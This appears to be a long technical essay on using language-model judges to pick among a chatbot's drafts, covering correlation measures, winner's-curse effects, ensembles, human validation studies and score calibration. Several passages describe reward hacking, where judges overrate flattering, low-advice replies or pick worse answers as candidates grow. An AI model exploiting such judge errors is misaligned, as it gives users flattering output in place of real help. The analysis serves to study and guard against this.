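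| Birdwatching, first draft | 8 | 7 |
| Birdwatching, second draft | 7 | 8 |
| Inheritance tax, first draft | 4 | 3 |
| Inheritance tax, second draft | 3 | 4 |

The correlation across all four replies is 0.88 because the judge gives higher scores to replies about birdwatching, which the chatbot is good at, than to replies about tax, which it is bad at. But for both prompts the judge scores the worse draft higher, so the within-prompt correlation is −1.

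In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Given these shares, agreement about prompts contributes about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about replies to the same prompt contributes only 0.06.

Agreement about prompts does no harm in comparisons of whole chatbots, because errors about single replies average out over thousands of prompts. Landesberg and Narayan found that judge scores calibrated on a small sample of reference scores ranked pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time on average. A developer can therefore use a judge to choose between models even if it is poor at choosing among the chosen model's replies.

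### Why recovery was below 27%

The simple model predicts a recovery of 27%, 6 points more than GPT-5 achieved. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties, errors that don't follow a normal distribution, and errors that are larger for some replies than for others.

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and at least two candidates tied for the highest score 99% of the time. Having so few scores isn't enough to explain the problem. In Landesberg's simulation of a judge with a fixed amount of noise, limiting the judge to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The larger problem is probably that similar drafts receive the same few scores.

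Breaking ties by averaging repeated scores also helped little. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score every reply five times and used the mean. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but it can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of about 500 prompts:

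| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery was within six points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, so the simple model works fairly well despite its assumptions. The table also shows that a recovery of 21% is not typical of all judges. But if a language model produced the reference scores, a judge that favors similar replies would look better than it is.

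Recovery also depends on which candidates are compared. For each prompt, the data included a deliberately unhelpful reply, which Landesberg left out of the main test. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, because almost any judge can spot such a reply. GPT-5 was no better than before at telling the four serious candidates apart.

Those candidates came from different models or instructions, whereas a chatbot usually drafts all its replies the same way. Landesberg tested same-way drafting in a small pilot, with four drafts from one model, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. With only 24 prompts, the recovery figure could easily be far off, but it comes from the set-up closest to a real chatbot.

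### Comparing two replies directly

A judge that gives two replies the same score may still prefer one when it compares them side by side. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of replies, again with GPT-5. Scoring the replies separately produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs and recovered 21.1% of the possible gain, while comparing them directly produced ties on only 3.9% and recovered 61.2%. When the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison picked the reply with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time.

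The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful reply, which raised the recovery figures. Choosing between two replies is also easier than choosing among four. The results for four candidates conflict. When Landesberg combined the comparisons available for each prompt, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But when the judge compared every pair of the four candidates, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5.

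These last tests used 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is almost four times its result on the 5,000 prompts, which suggests that the smaller samples are a poor guide to results elsewhere. Direct comparison looks promising for two drafts, but a developer with four drafts would have to test it.

### Whether more candidates help

In the simple model, more candidates always help, though each one adds less than the last. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws rises from 1.03 at N = 4 to 2.16 at N = 40, so the gain from selection should be 2.1 times as large with 40 candidates as with 4.

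Zhang and colleagues measured a rise from 7.8 to 17.2 points on medical and scientific questions, and that factor of 2.2 is close to the one above. Their judges showed no sign of getting worse as the number of candidates grew.

Their set-up was favourable, however. The final grader used the same rubrics the judges were given, and one of the two judges came from the grader's model family. If a judge and the grader overrated the same answers, those errors would count as gains. The answers also came from models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so they probably had more room for improvement than a strong chatbot's drafts would.

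Generating more candidates can make the chosen reply worse if the judge makes its largest errors on bad replies. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's drafts are plain, with a score of 6 and a true quality of 5. Another 38% are good, with a score and a true quality of 8. The other 2% flatter the user at length and give almost no advice, but the judge scores them 10 when their true quality is 2.

| Candidates | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
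|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 9.5 | 3.6 |

Four candidates usually include a good draft and rarely include a flattering one. With 64 candidates, at least one is flattering 73% of the time, and a flattering draft then always gets the highest score. The highest score keeps rising as candidates are added, so the developer can't detect the problem from the scores alone.

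*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this by comparing the highest scores of right answers with the highest scores of wrong ones. As more candidates are drawn, selection keeps improving if right answers dominate the very top scores, even if extreme scores are common, and gets worse if wrong answers dominate them. The paper also derives a rule for when to stop drawing candidates. On datasets where extra candidates made results worse, the rule gave better results than ordinary best-of-N selection and used much less computation.

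The decline can be severe. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer reasoning problems. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict which replies people prefer, chose among up to 512 answers. In grade-school mathematics, the chosen answer was right 79.3% of the time at the best number of candidates and 71.5% at 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A chatbot would rarely draft 512 replies, and today's strongest judges are far better than this reward model, so these figures don't show what is likely with four drafts.

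*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges scored a research agent's original work above a version in which an editing model had inserted a specific flaw. Even the best judge did so for only 47.5% of pairs of reports, with ties counted as failures. Accuracy dropped further when the original was compared with four to seven flawed versions, especially when judges had to read the agent's whole working process. But some drop is expected, because finding the single best item gets harder as the number of items grows. In the simple model, too, a larger N makes the judge less likely to find the best candidate, even though the average quality of its choice goes up.

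The same caution applies to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), in which judges without a reference answer assessed 1,920 programs, 16 for each problem. After selection, the rate at which the judges called the chosen programs correct differed from the rate at which those programs passed their tests. This happened with judges from several model families, and which rate was higher depended on how strict the instruction was. When the judges' rate was higher, their scores were too high, but the winner's curse alone would cause that, so it doesn't show that the chosen programs were worse than a random pick.

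In that study, every judge that could solve the problems was harder to fool when it had to commit to its own solution before judging. The same step hurt the smallest judge, which couldn't solve them. For a birdwatching question, the equivalent might be to have the judge list what a good answer needs before it reads the drafts, but the study didn't test open-ended questions.

### Penalising uncertain scores

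A judge whose scores are noisier for some candidates than for others will choose those candidates too often. Suppose three ordinary drafts have a true quality of 0, and the judge's errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 0.5. A fourth, unusual draft has a true quality of −0.5, but the errors in scoring it have a standard deviation of 2. The judge scores this draft highest about a third of the time, even though it is the worst of the four and a random pick would choose it only a quarter of the time.

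Pessimistic selection tries to correct this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted score = s(x, y) − λ u(x, y)

where u is an estimate of how uncertain the score is and λ sets the size of the penalty. The system sends the reply with the highest adjusted score.

Yu, Wu and Block estimate u from how unusual an answer is. They train a small network on the writing model's ordinary answers to predict what the reward model computes internally for those answers. The network's error is small for typical answers and large for strange ones, so they use it as the penalty. Training the network requires prompts but no human ratings.

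The table shows the share of correct answers at the best number of candidates and then at 512:

| Task | Score only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on grade-school math problems. On the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical answer. The reward model was evidently so unreliable there that using its scores made the choice worse.

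One reason the penalty worked may be specific to these tasks. The instructions required a particular format for the final answer, and the penalty favoured answers that followed it. For one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong explanation in the wrong format first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

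In open conversation, penalizing unusual replies would remove some strange ones that the judge had scored too highly, but it would also count against interesting ones, as a judge's preference for familiar text does. A developer could instead measure uncertainty in a way that doesn't depend on how typical a reply is, such as by the spread of several scores for the same reply.

A simpler alternative is soft best-of-N selection, which draws a reply at random but gives higher-scored replies a better chance. This makes a badly overrated reply less likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robots that chose among 75 candidate actions. The benefit was modest, and no single setting gave the best results for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

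### Averaging several judges

An ensemble scores each reply with several judges and uses the average. If the judges make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error for J equally noisy judges as

σ_e² × (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors about the same replies. The ensemble is as good as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges.

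*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine language models were on a classification task. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Applying these figures to the model in which quality and noise vary equally gives:

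| Judges | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1 | 71% |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 95% |
| 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 85% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 71% |

Nine judges with partly shared errors are clearly better than one, but adding another 91 of the same kind barely helps. A developer would do better to look for judges that make different mistakes. Using several judges will help less if their errors are more correlated on relevance than on this classification task.

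Averaging preserves any error the judges share, but the error affects the choice only if it favors some replies over others. Overrating every reply to a prompt equally doesn't change which one is chosen. If the judges all give an extra point to drafts that begin by repeating the user's message, such drafts win too often. Drawing more candidates then raises the chance that one of them benefits from the shared error.

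Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same set of scores could come from accurate judges of a good reply or from judges that all overrate a worse one by the same amount. A system that uses agreement between judges to measure confidence may therefore assign its highest confidence to scores that contain a shared error.

Their own test used five scoring models and 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems. On the 120 problems set aside for the final test, averaging the five models' scores selected a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than single models did on average. Averaging also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better at finding correct answers than the plain average. The choice was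 unusually hard because the writing model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt.

Finding shared errors requires a reference from outside the ensemble, but if that reference underrates a reply, every judge will appear to have overrated it. Noise in the reference therefore looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors would solve this. But when they compared two models from different families as references, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 in mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Chatbots often get open-ended prompts, and on these the two references tended to put the replies in opposite orders.

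## Checking model scores against human judgements

If two language models rank the same replies in opposite orders, only people can show which order is closer to what users want. A developer who plans to let a model choose a chatbot's replies therefore needs human ratings of those replies, and the way the developer collects the ratings can make the model look much better or worse than it is.

### Designing the study

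A study of a judge that picks one of four drafts could run as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users have sent, each with the conversation before it. Prompts that developers invent tend to be tidier than real ones.
2. Draft four candidates for each prompt with the live chatbot's own settings. Adding drafts from a weaker model would make the judge's task too easy.
3. Ask several people to rate every candidate, not only the one that the judge chose. Ratings of the chosen replies can reveal inflation, but they can't show whether the judge passed over something better.
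4. Give the raters the same question and scale as the judge, and hide both the judge's scores and the writer's name. Someone who knows that the judge gave a reply a 9 may look for reasons to agree.
5. Shuffle the candidates separately for each rater, so that no draft benefits from always coming first.
6. Set half of the prompts aside. Use the other half to choose the judge and its instructions, and calculate the final results on the prompts that played no part in those choices.
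7. Report the results for each type of prompt, such as advice, factual questions and small talk, as well as overall.

For best-of-N selection, the main results are recovery and the within-prompt correlation. If the system also compares scores with a threshold, the developer needs the mean bias as well.

The sample has to be fairly large. If the judge finds the best candidate about half of the time, the margin of error on that figure is 20 percentage points either way with 24 prompts and 5 with 400. A type of prompt that makes up a quarter of the 400 still has a margin of 10 points. If five people rate four candidates for each of the 400 prompts, they produce 8,000 ratings, which take about 67 hours at 30 seconds each.

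The sixth step protects against choosing instructions that happen to suit one set of items. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a check at Microsoft. The researchers had GPT-4 label 3,000 documents from a 2004 TREC search collection, using 32 versions of the instructions. They then split the documents at random 1,000 times, picked the version that agreed best with TREC's assessors on one half, and tested it on the other. The chosen version beat the plainest one every time. When they repeated the test with 42 paraphrases of the best version, the chosen paraphrase beat the original wording in 989 of the 1,000 splits.

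This is reassuring about tuning a judge's instructions, but documents for the same query could land in both halves, so the test is weaker evidence of how the instructions would do on new queries. A chatbot developer should keep all the candidate replies for a prompt on the same side of the split.

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even if the judge is nearly useless, because two raters who both say "relevant" most of the time will often agree by accident. In this invented example, a judge and a person label 100 replies:

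| | Person: relevant | Person: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: relevant** | 91 | 5 |
| **Judge: not relevant** | 3 | 1 |

They agree on 92 replies, but the judge caught only one of the six that the person found irrelevant. Cohen's kappa allows for accidental agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the person had labelled independently at the same rates. The judge called 96% of the replies relevant and the person 94%, so p_e = 0.96 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16, not far above the 0 expected from chance. A judge that called every reply relevant would have agreed with the person more often, 94% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

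Kappa is unstable when one label is rare, as "not relevant" will be for a good chatbot's drafts. If the judge had flagged three of the six irrelevant replies, kappa would have jumped to 0.47. A developer should print the table of counts next to kappa.

For graded ratings, a weighted version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha does this too, and it also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

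α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Suppose disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings. If it averages 1.2 for ratings of the same reply and 3.0 for ratings drawn at random, alpha is 1 − 1.2/3.0 = 0.6.

The definition of disagreement can matter more than the choice between kappa and alpha. Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, compared GPT-4o's grades with those of TREC's assessors on the 2019 collection. For the same grades, weighted kappa was 0.58 and alpha was 0.34. When the researchers reduced the four grades to yes or no, the two statistics were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.51. The most likely explanation for the gap is that their alpha counted a near miss as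 a full disagreement.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs of items that both rank the same way, subtracting the pairs they rank in opposite ways, and dividing by the total number of pairs. In the birdwatching example, the judge and the human raters agreed on two of the six pairs of replies and disagreed on three, and one pair was tied, so tau is (2 − 3) / 6 = −0.17. Without ties, a tau of 0.8 means 90% of the pairs are in the same order. For best-of-N selection, the developer should calculate tau separately for each prompt and average the results.

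### How far people agree with one another

A model that scores replies can't predict the part of a rating that depends on one person's mood or taste. Suppose that two people's ratings of the same replies have a correlation of 0.5, and that the differences between them are random. Even if the model's scores perfectly matched people's average opinion of every reply, they would have a correlation of only 0.71 with one person's ratings, 0.87 with the average of three people's ratings and 0.91 with the average of five. A developer who checked the scores against one rater per reply might therefore reject an excellent model.

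The same figures show why "as good as human agreement" is a weak standard. A judge with a correlation of 0.55 with individual raters would agree with them more than they agree with one another, but would still fall well short of the possible 0.71.

Noisy ratings also distort recovery, through the same winner's curse that affects a judge's scores. Suppose that four drafts are equally good, five people rate each one, and each draft's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the four averages will still be about 0.7 points above their mean, so the judge will seem to have missed a gain that doesn't exist. One remedy is to choose the best draft using half of the raters and measure its quality using only the other half.

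### When several ratings are defensible

Adding more raters doesn't help if each of them could reasonably have given a different answer. A rater might think a list of binoculars is relevant to a new birdwatcher because it's about birdwatching, but also irrelevant because it doesn't explain how to start. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer, from a response set, where the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

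Forced choices lose information that no analysis can recover. In this invented example, two groups of 100 people rate a reply:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 yes, 40 no |
| Second group | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 yes, 40 no |

The second result depends on the assumption that people who accept both answers choose each equally often. The forced choices are identical in the two groups, but a judge that says "no" contradicts 60 people in the first and only 20 in the second. A judge may also say "no" whenever both answers are reasonable, in which case a comparison with forced choices will count many acceptable verdicts as errors.

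Measuring agreement with response sets instead of forced choices can change which judge a developer picks. When Guerdan and colleagues compared judges on whether online comments were toxic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on agreement with forced choices and Mistral Small ranked second to last. On agreement with response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well. The published version reports that, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen in the usual way performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

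The toxicity example depends on an assumption, however. The dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to estimate what share of the people who rejected the label "toxic" would also have accepted it if they could have chosen both answers. Among the five judges analysed, Claude remained the best when that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small overtook it at 30%.

The simplest solution is to write instructions that settle the unclear cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with complete instructions was as useful for choosing a judge as three per item with incomplete instructions. A chatbot developer could also ask raters to mark every draft they would be happy to receive, then count how often the judge picks one of those. To learn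 whether the judge picks the best draft, the developer would still need people to rate the drafts.

### The alternative annotator test

Agreement statistics don't come with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one, based on whether a model represents a group of raters as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

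1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, measure how close that person's rating is to the ratings of the others, and how close the model's rating is to the same ratings.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model.
4. Test statistically whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the cost of human work.
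5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three people give a reply a 3, a 6 and a 7, and the model gives it a 6. When the test leaves out the person who gave the 3, the root-mean-square difference from the other two people's scores is 0.7 points for the model and 3.5 points for the person left out. The test therefore counts this item as a win for the model.

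Calderon and colleagues set a generous allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If an expert is at least as close on 80% of the items and the model on 70%, the model can still beat the expert, given enough items. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but may not be as good as the expert.

The study tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts judge which of two chatbot conversations is better. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time (kappa 0.49). Yet GPT-4o did not beat any of the experts when its instructions contained no examples.

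The data may partly explain the failure. Most of the MT-Bench items had only two raters, so leaving one out meant comparing the model and that person with only the other rater. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement among raters makes the test harder to pass. On a dataset of summaries, most models passed for relevance and coherence but failed for consistency and fluency, so a developer should test each quality separately.

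The developer can apply the test to best-of-N selection by treating each set of four drafts as one item and each person's favourite draft as the rating.

### The dispute over relevance labels in search

Search researchers have argued for several years about whether language models can replace the people who label documents as relevant. Researchers use these labels mainly to compare search systems. A system scores higher on a query if it puts relevant documents near the top, and its overall score is an average over many queries. Researchers can therefore compare a model's labels with human labels one by one, or check whether both sets produce the same ranking of systems.

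Thomas and colleagues compared GPT-4's relevance judgements with those of TREC's assessors. This reference was unusually good because the assessors had written the queries themselves and knew what they were looking for. On single documents, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across the 32 versions of the instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.72 across paraphrases of the best version. In earlier studies of similar material, kappa was 0.24 to 0.52 for crowdworkers, 0.58 for people working in a laboratory, and 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors. With good instructions, GPT-4 therefore agreed with the assessors about as well as other people did.

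The rankings of 110 system runs (sets of results submitted by search teams) were closer, with a tau of 0.77 to 0.86 depending on how the researchers scored the runs. On another collection, labels from different human assessors had produced a tau of 0.94. But when Thomas and colleagues ranked the 250 queries by how badly a search system handled them, tau was only 0.42 to 0.44, so 71% to 72% of query pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

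Microsoft did not release its tool, so other researchers built an open version. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reports that this version reproduced the original results. TREC then used it alongside human assessors in a 2024 evaluation of 77 runs from 19 teams. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) found that the tool's labels produced a similar ranking of the runs to fully manual labels, and concluded that they could replace manual labels for ranking runs. The human assessors were stricter than the tool in judging relevance.

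The best-known critics of model judges are Charles Clarke, Laura Dietz, and Ian Soboroff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs TREC. According to *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), they argue that models should not fully replace people as the source of the correct labels. Clarke and Dietz reported that model judges may favour search systems that also use language models to rank documents.

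Evaluation becomes circular when the same model supplies both the ranking and the labels. If a search system orders its results by a language model's relevance scores, and a researcher evaluates it with labels from that model, the system will get a perfect score. A better system would score lower wherever its ranking differed from the model's, even if people preferred its results. Similarly, if a developer evaluates best-of-N selection with the same scores the judge used to choose the replies, recovery will be 100% for any judge.

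Critics also point to lower agreement when comparing good systems. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites an earlier study in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems. Saha and colleagues also asked models to highlight every passage relevant to a query in Wikipedia articles that people had already highlighted in the same way. Some models called too many articles relevant, while larger, newer ones called too few. The models had particular trouble when only a small passage in a long article was relevant. An article-level label could hide this, since a model can call an article relevant because of the wrong passage.

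### Why both sides can be right

Averages can be accurate even if the individual labels are not. Suppose a judge's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point:

| Comparison | True difference | Chance that the judge gets the order right |
|---|---|---|
| Two single replies | 0.5 points | 64% |
| Two systems, averaged over 100 prompts | 0.5 points | over 99.9% |
| Two similar systems, averaged over 100 prompts | 0.05 points | 64% |

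The first two rows explain how a judge that often misjudges single items can still rank systems well. The third row explains how the ranking can become unreliable among the best systems, which differ less. That row probably also explains Thomas and colleagues' lower tau for queries, since a query's score depends on far fewer labels than a system's does.

Averaging over prompts doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system. If a judge adds 0.6 points to every reply from the worse of two systems, and the true difference is 0.5, more prompts will make the researcher more certain of the wrong ranking. The good results from using a judge to rank systems therefore depend on the judge not favouring one kind of system, an assumption Clarke and Dietz question.

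In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) found the same contrast with a newer judge, the decision model Jev. They tested it on two collections of legal and legislative documents that experts had labelled on a three-point scale. Jev's labels matched the experts' for 54.8% of the documents in one collection and 64.9% in the other. Yet its labels ranked sets of 15 and 16 search systems almost as the experts' labels did, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93.

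The first row describes a chatbot choosing a reply. The chatbot compares a few single replies, usually similar ones, and its errors can't average out before the user sees the result. The strong evidence that judges can rank search systems is therefore of little help in deciding whether a judge can choose between four drafts.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

A developer may want to know how highly people would rate a chatbot's replies on average. Human ratings are accurate but few, and a judge's scores are plentiful but often inflated. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them:

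estimated human average = average judge score on the large set + average of (human rating − judge score) on the small set

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 replies and gives them an average of 8.0. People rate another 200 replies, drawn at random in the same way, and give them an average of 6.4. The judge gives those 200 an average of 7.9, so its scores are 1.5 points too high on average, and the corrected average for the chatbot is 8.0 − 1.5 = 6.5.

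The 200 human ratings alone would have given 6.4, which is also an unbiased estimate. Using the judge makes the estimate more precise. If the human ratings and the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.8, the margin of error is 0.18 points with the judge, compared with 0.28 for the human ratings alone. The developer would have needed about 476 human ratings to match that precision without the judge.

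A poor judge can make the estimate worse. With a correlation of 0.47, the difference between the human rating and the judge's score varies slightly more than the human ratings do, so the developer would get a better estimate from the human ratings alone. A later version of the method solves this by giving the judge's scores a smaller weight. With the best weight, the 200 ratings would give an estimate as precise as one from about 255 human ratings without the judge.

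These corrections don't help the chatbot choose a reply, because all the candidates for a prompt get the same correction, even if the developer calculates a separate one for each type of prompt.

The small sample must also resemble the replies the developer wants to evaluate. If the 200 replies are random drafts and the 10,000 are best-of-N winners, the correction will be too small because of the winner's curse. To estimate the quality of the replies users receive, the developer should have people rate a random sample of them.

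### Annotators, users and live tests

Paid annotators can rate every candidate, including those the chatbot would never have sent. But they didn't write the message, so they may misunderstand what the user wanted. Thomas and colleagues give the example of someone who types a query to reach a particular website. Annotators who don't realise this will fail to reward the search engine for finding it, and adding annotators who share the misunderstanding won't help.

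Microsoft asked searchers, who included employees, contractors and members of the public, to mark results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of their search. Their labels produced about 2.5 million pairs in which one result was better than the other. Against this reference, the company's typical crowdworkers were the least accurate labellers. Compared with them, its best crowdworkers were 19% more accurate, its employees 24% and GPT-4 28%. If the reference had come from the crowdworkers, every case in which GPT-4 matched the searcher's preference better than they did would have counted as an error. GPT-4 had some advantage because Microsoft had picked the best of several prompts for it.

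After the company adopted the model, trained assessors relabelled a sample of its recently labelled items every week, and a team investigated any change in how often the assessors and the model disagreed. Large changes were rare, and when the team investigated, it found the model right as often as the assessors. The system also regularly relabelled a fixed set of queries so that an unexpected change in the model would show up quickly.

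A chatbot developer can get similar data by occasionally showing a user two drafts in random order and asking which is better. The user knows what they meant by their request, and sees a draft that the judge would have rejected. But users who answer may differ from those who don't.

In a live test, the developer randomly assigns users to two versions of the chatbot. One version sends the judge's choice, and the other sends a random draft from the same number of candidates. Both should take the same time to reply, since Chai's users had shorter conversations after a one-second delay. The developer then compares an outcome such as the share of users who say their problem was solved.

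A live test with users evaluates the whole system under real conditions, which annotators can't do. But each user sees only one draft, so the test can't show which draft was best for a given message. It also needs many users if the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the measured share from 80% to 81%, at the usual significance level, the developer needs about 25,000 users in each group. Detecting a rise to 85% takes only about 900 per group.

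A live test also inherits the flaws of its outcome measure. If the outcome is conversation length, a judge may win by picking replies that withhold the useful part. Annotators who rate the same replies for usefulness could reveal this. When the annotators and the live test disagree, the developer should read the conversations behind the difference before trusting either.

### Why a language model can't be the reference

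Comparing the judge with a stronger language model is no substitute for checking it against human judgements. High agreement would show that the two models score replies similarly, but people may judge them differently. Suppose that each model's score is the sum of a reply's true quality and a bonus for polished prose, that both models give the same bonuses, and that quality and the bonus are independent and have equal variance. The two models' scores would have a correlation of 1 with each other, but only 0.71 with true quality.

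Disagreement with a model's labels is just as hard to interpret. Language models produced the reference labels for two of Fernandes and Pereira's four collections, though an expert reviewed one of the two sets. In the other set, Jev gave a higher grade to 566 of the 1,039 passages labelled irrelevant. If people had assigned those labels, Jev's grades would look inflated. Because a model assigned them, the result could equally mean that the labels were too strict, and people would have to read the passages to find out which.

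## Correcting the scores

A correction that uses only the judge's score must give two replies with the same score the same corrected score, so it can fix the level of the scores but not their order. To change which reply ranks first, the developer has to give the correction other information about the replies or change the judge.

| Correction | Can change the level | Can change which draft wins |
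|---|---|---|
| One increasing map from scores to human ratings | Yes | Only by creating ties |
| A separate increasing map for each type of prompt | Yes | Only by creating ties |
| A map that also uses the reply's length | Yes | Yes |
| Equal shrinkage towards the prompt's average | Yes | No |
| Training the judge | Yes | Yes |

Pairwise judging, penalties for uncertainty, panels of judges and a judge from another model family can also change which reply ranks first, but they don't need human ratings.

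### Maps that use only the score

Suppose people have labelled 100 of a chatbot's replies as good or not good, 20 at each score from 6 to 10. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the labels:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The software picks the a and b that make the observed labels most likely. For the invented labels below, a is 0.65 and b is −5.05.

Among curves that never fall as the score rises, isotonic regression finds the one with the smallest squared error against the labels, without assuming a formula for it. It starts from the share of good replies at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share, it merges the two groups and gives both their combined average.

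| Judge's score | Good replies | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24% | 20% |
| 7 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 38% | 40% |
| 8 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 54% | **60%** |
| 9 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 69% | **60%** |
| 10 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 81% | 85% |

People liked the replies scored 8 more often than those scored 9, so isotonic regression pools the two groups and gives both the same corrected score, 0.6 (24 good replies out of 40). A chatbot with one draft at 8 and another at 9 would now pick at random. Platt scaling keeps the 9 ahead. Neither method can put the 8 ahead without reversing the whole scale, which Platt scaling would do only if a were negative. The developer can avoid the new ties by choosing replies with the raw scores and using the corrected ones only for thresholds and display.

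In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 such corrections with four judges on five sets of texts that people had rated from 1 to 5. They fitted each correction on part of the data and measured its error on a separate 30%. Fourteen of the 17 brought the scores significantly closer to the human ratings. The median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction.

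Quantile matching did best overall. It replaces each score with the human rating at the same position in the ranking. If half of the judge's scores are below 8 and half of the human ratings are below 6, an 8 becomes a 6. The corrected scores have the same spread as the human ratings, but they would even if the judge scored at random. Morandi (2026) points out in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* that the method ignores which rating belongs to which reply. To set a threshold, the developer needs to know how good replies with a given score are on average, which Platt scaling and isotonic regression estimate directly.

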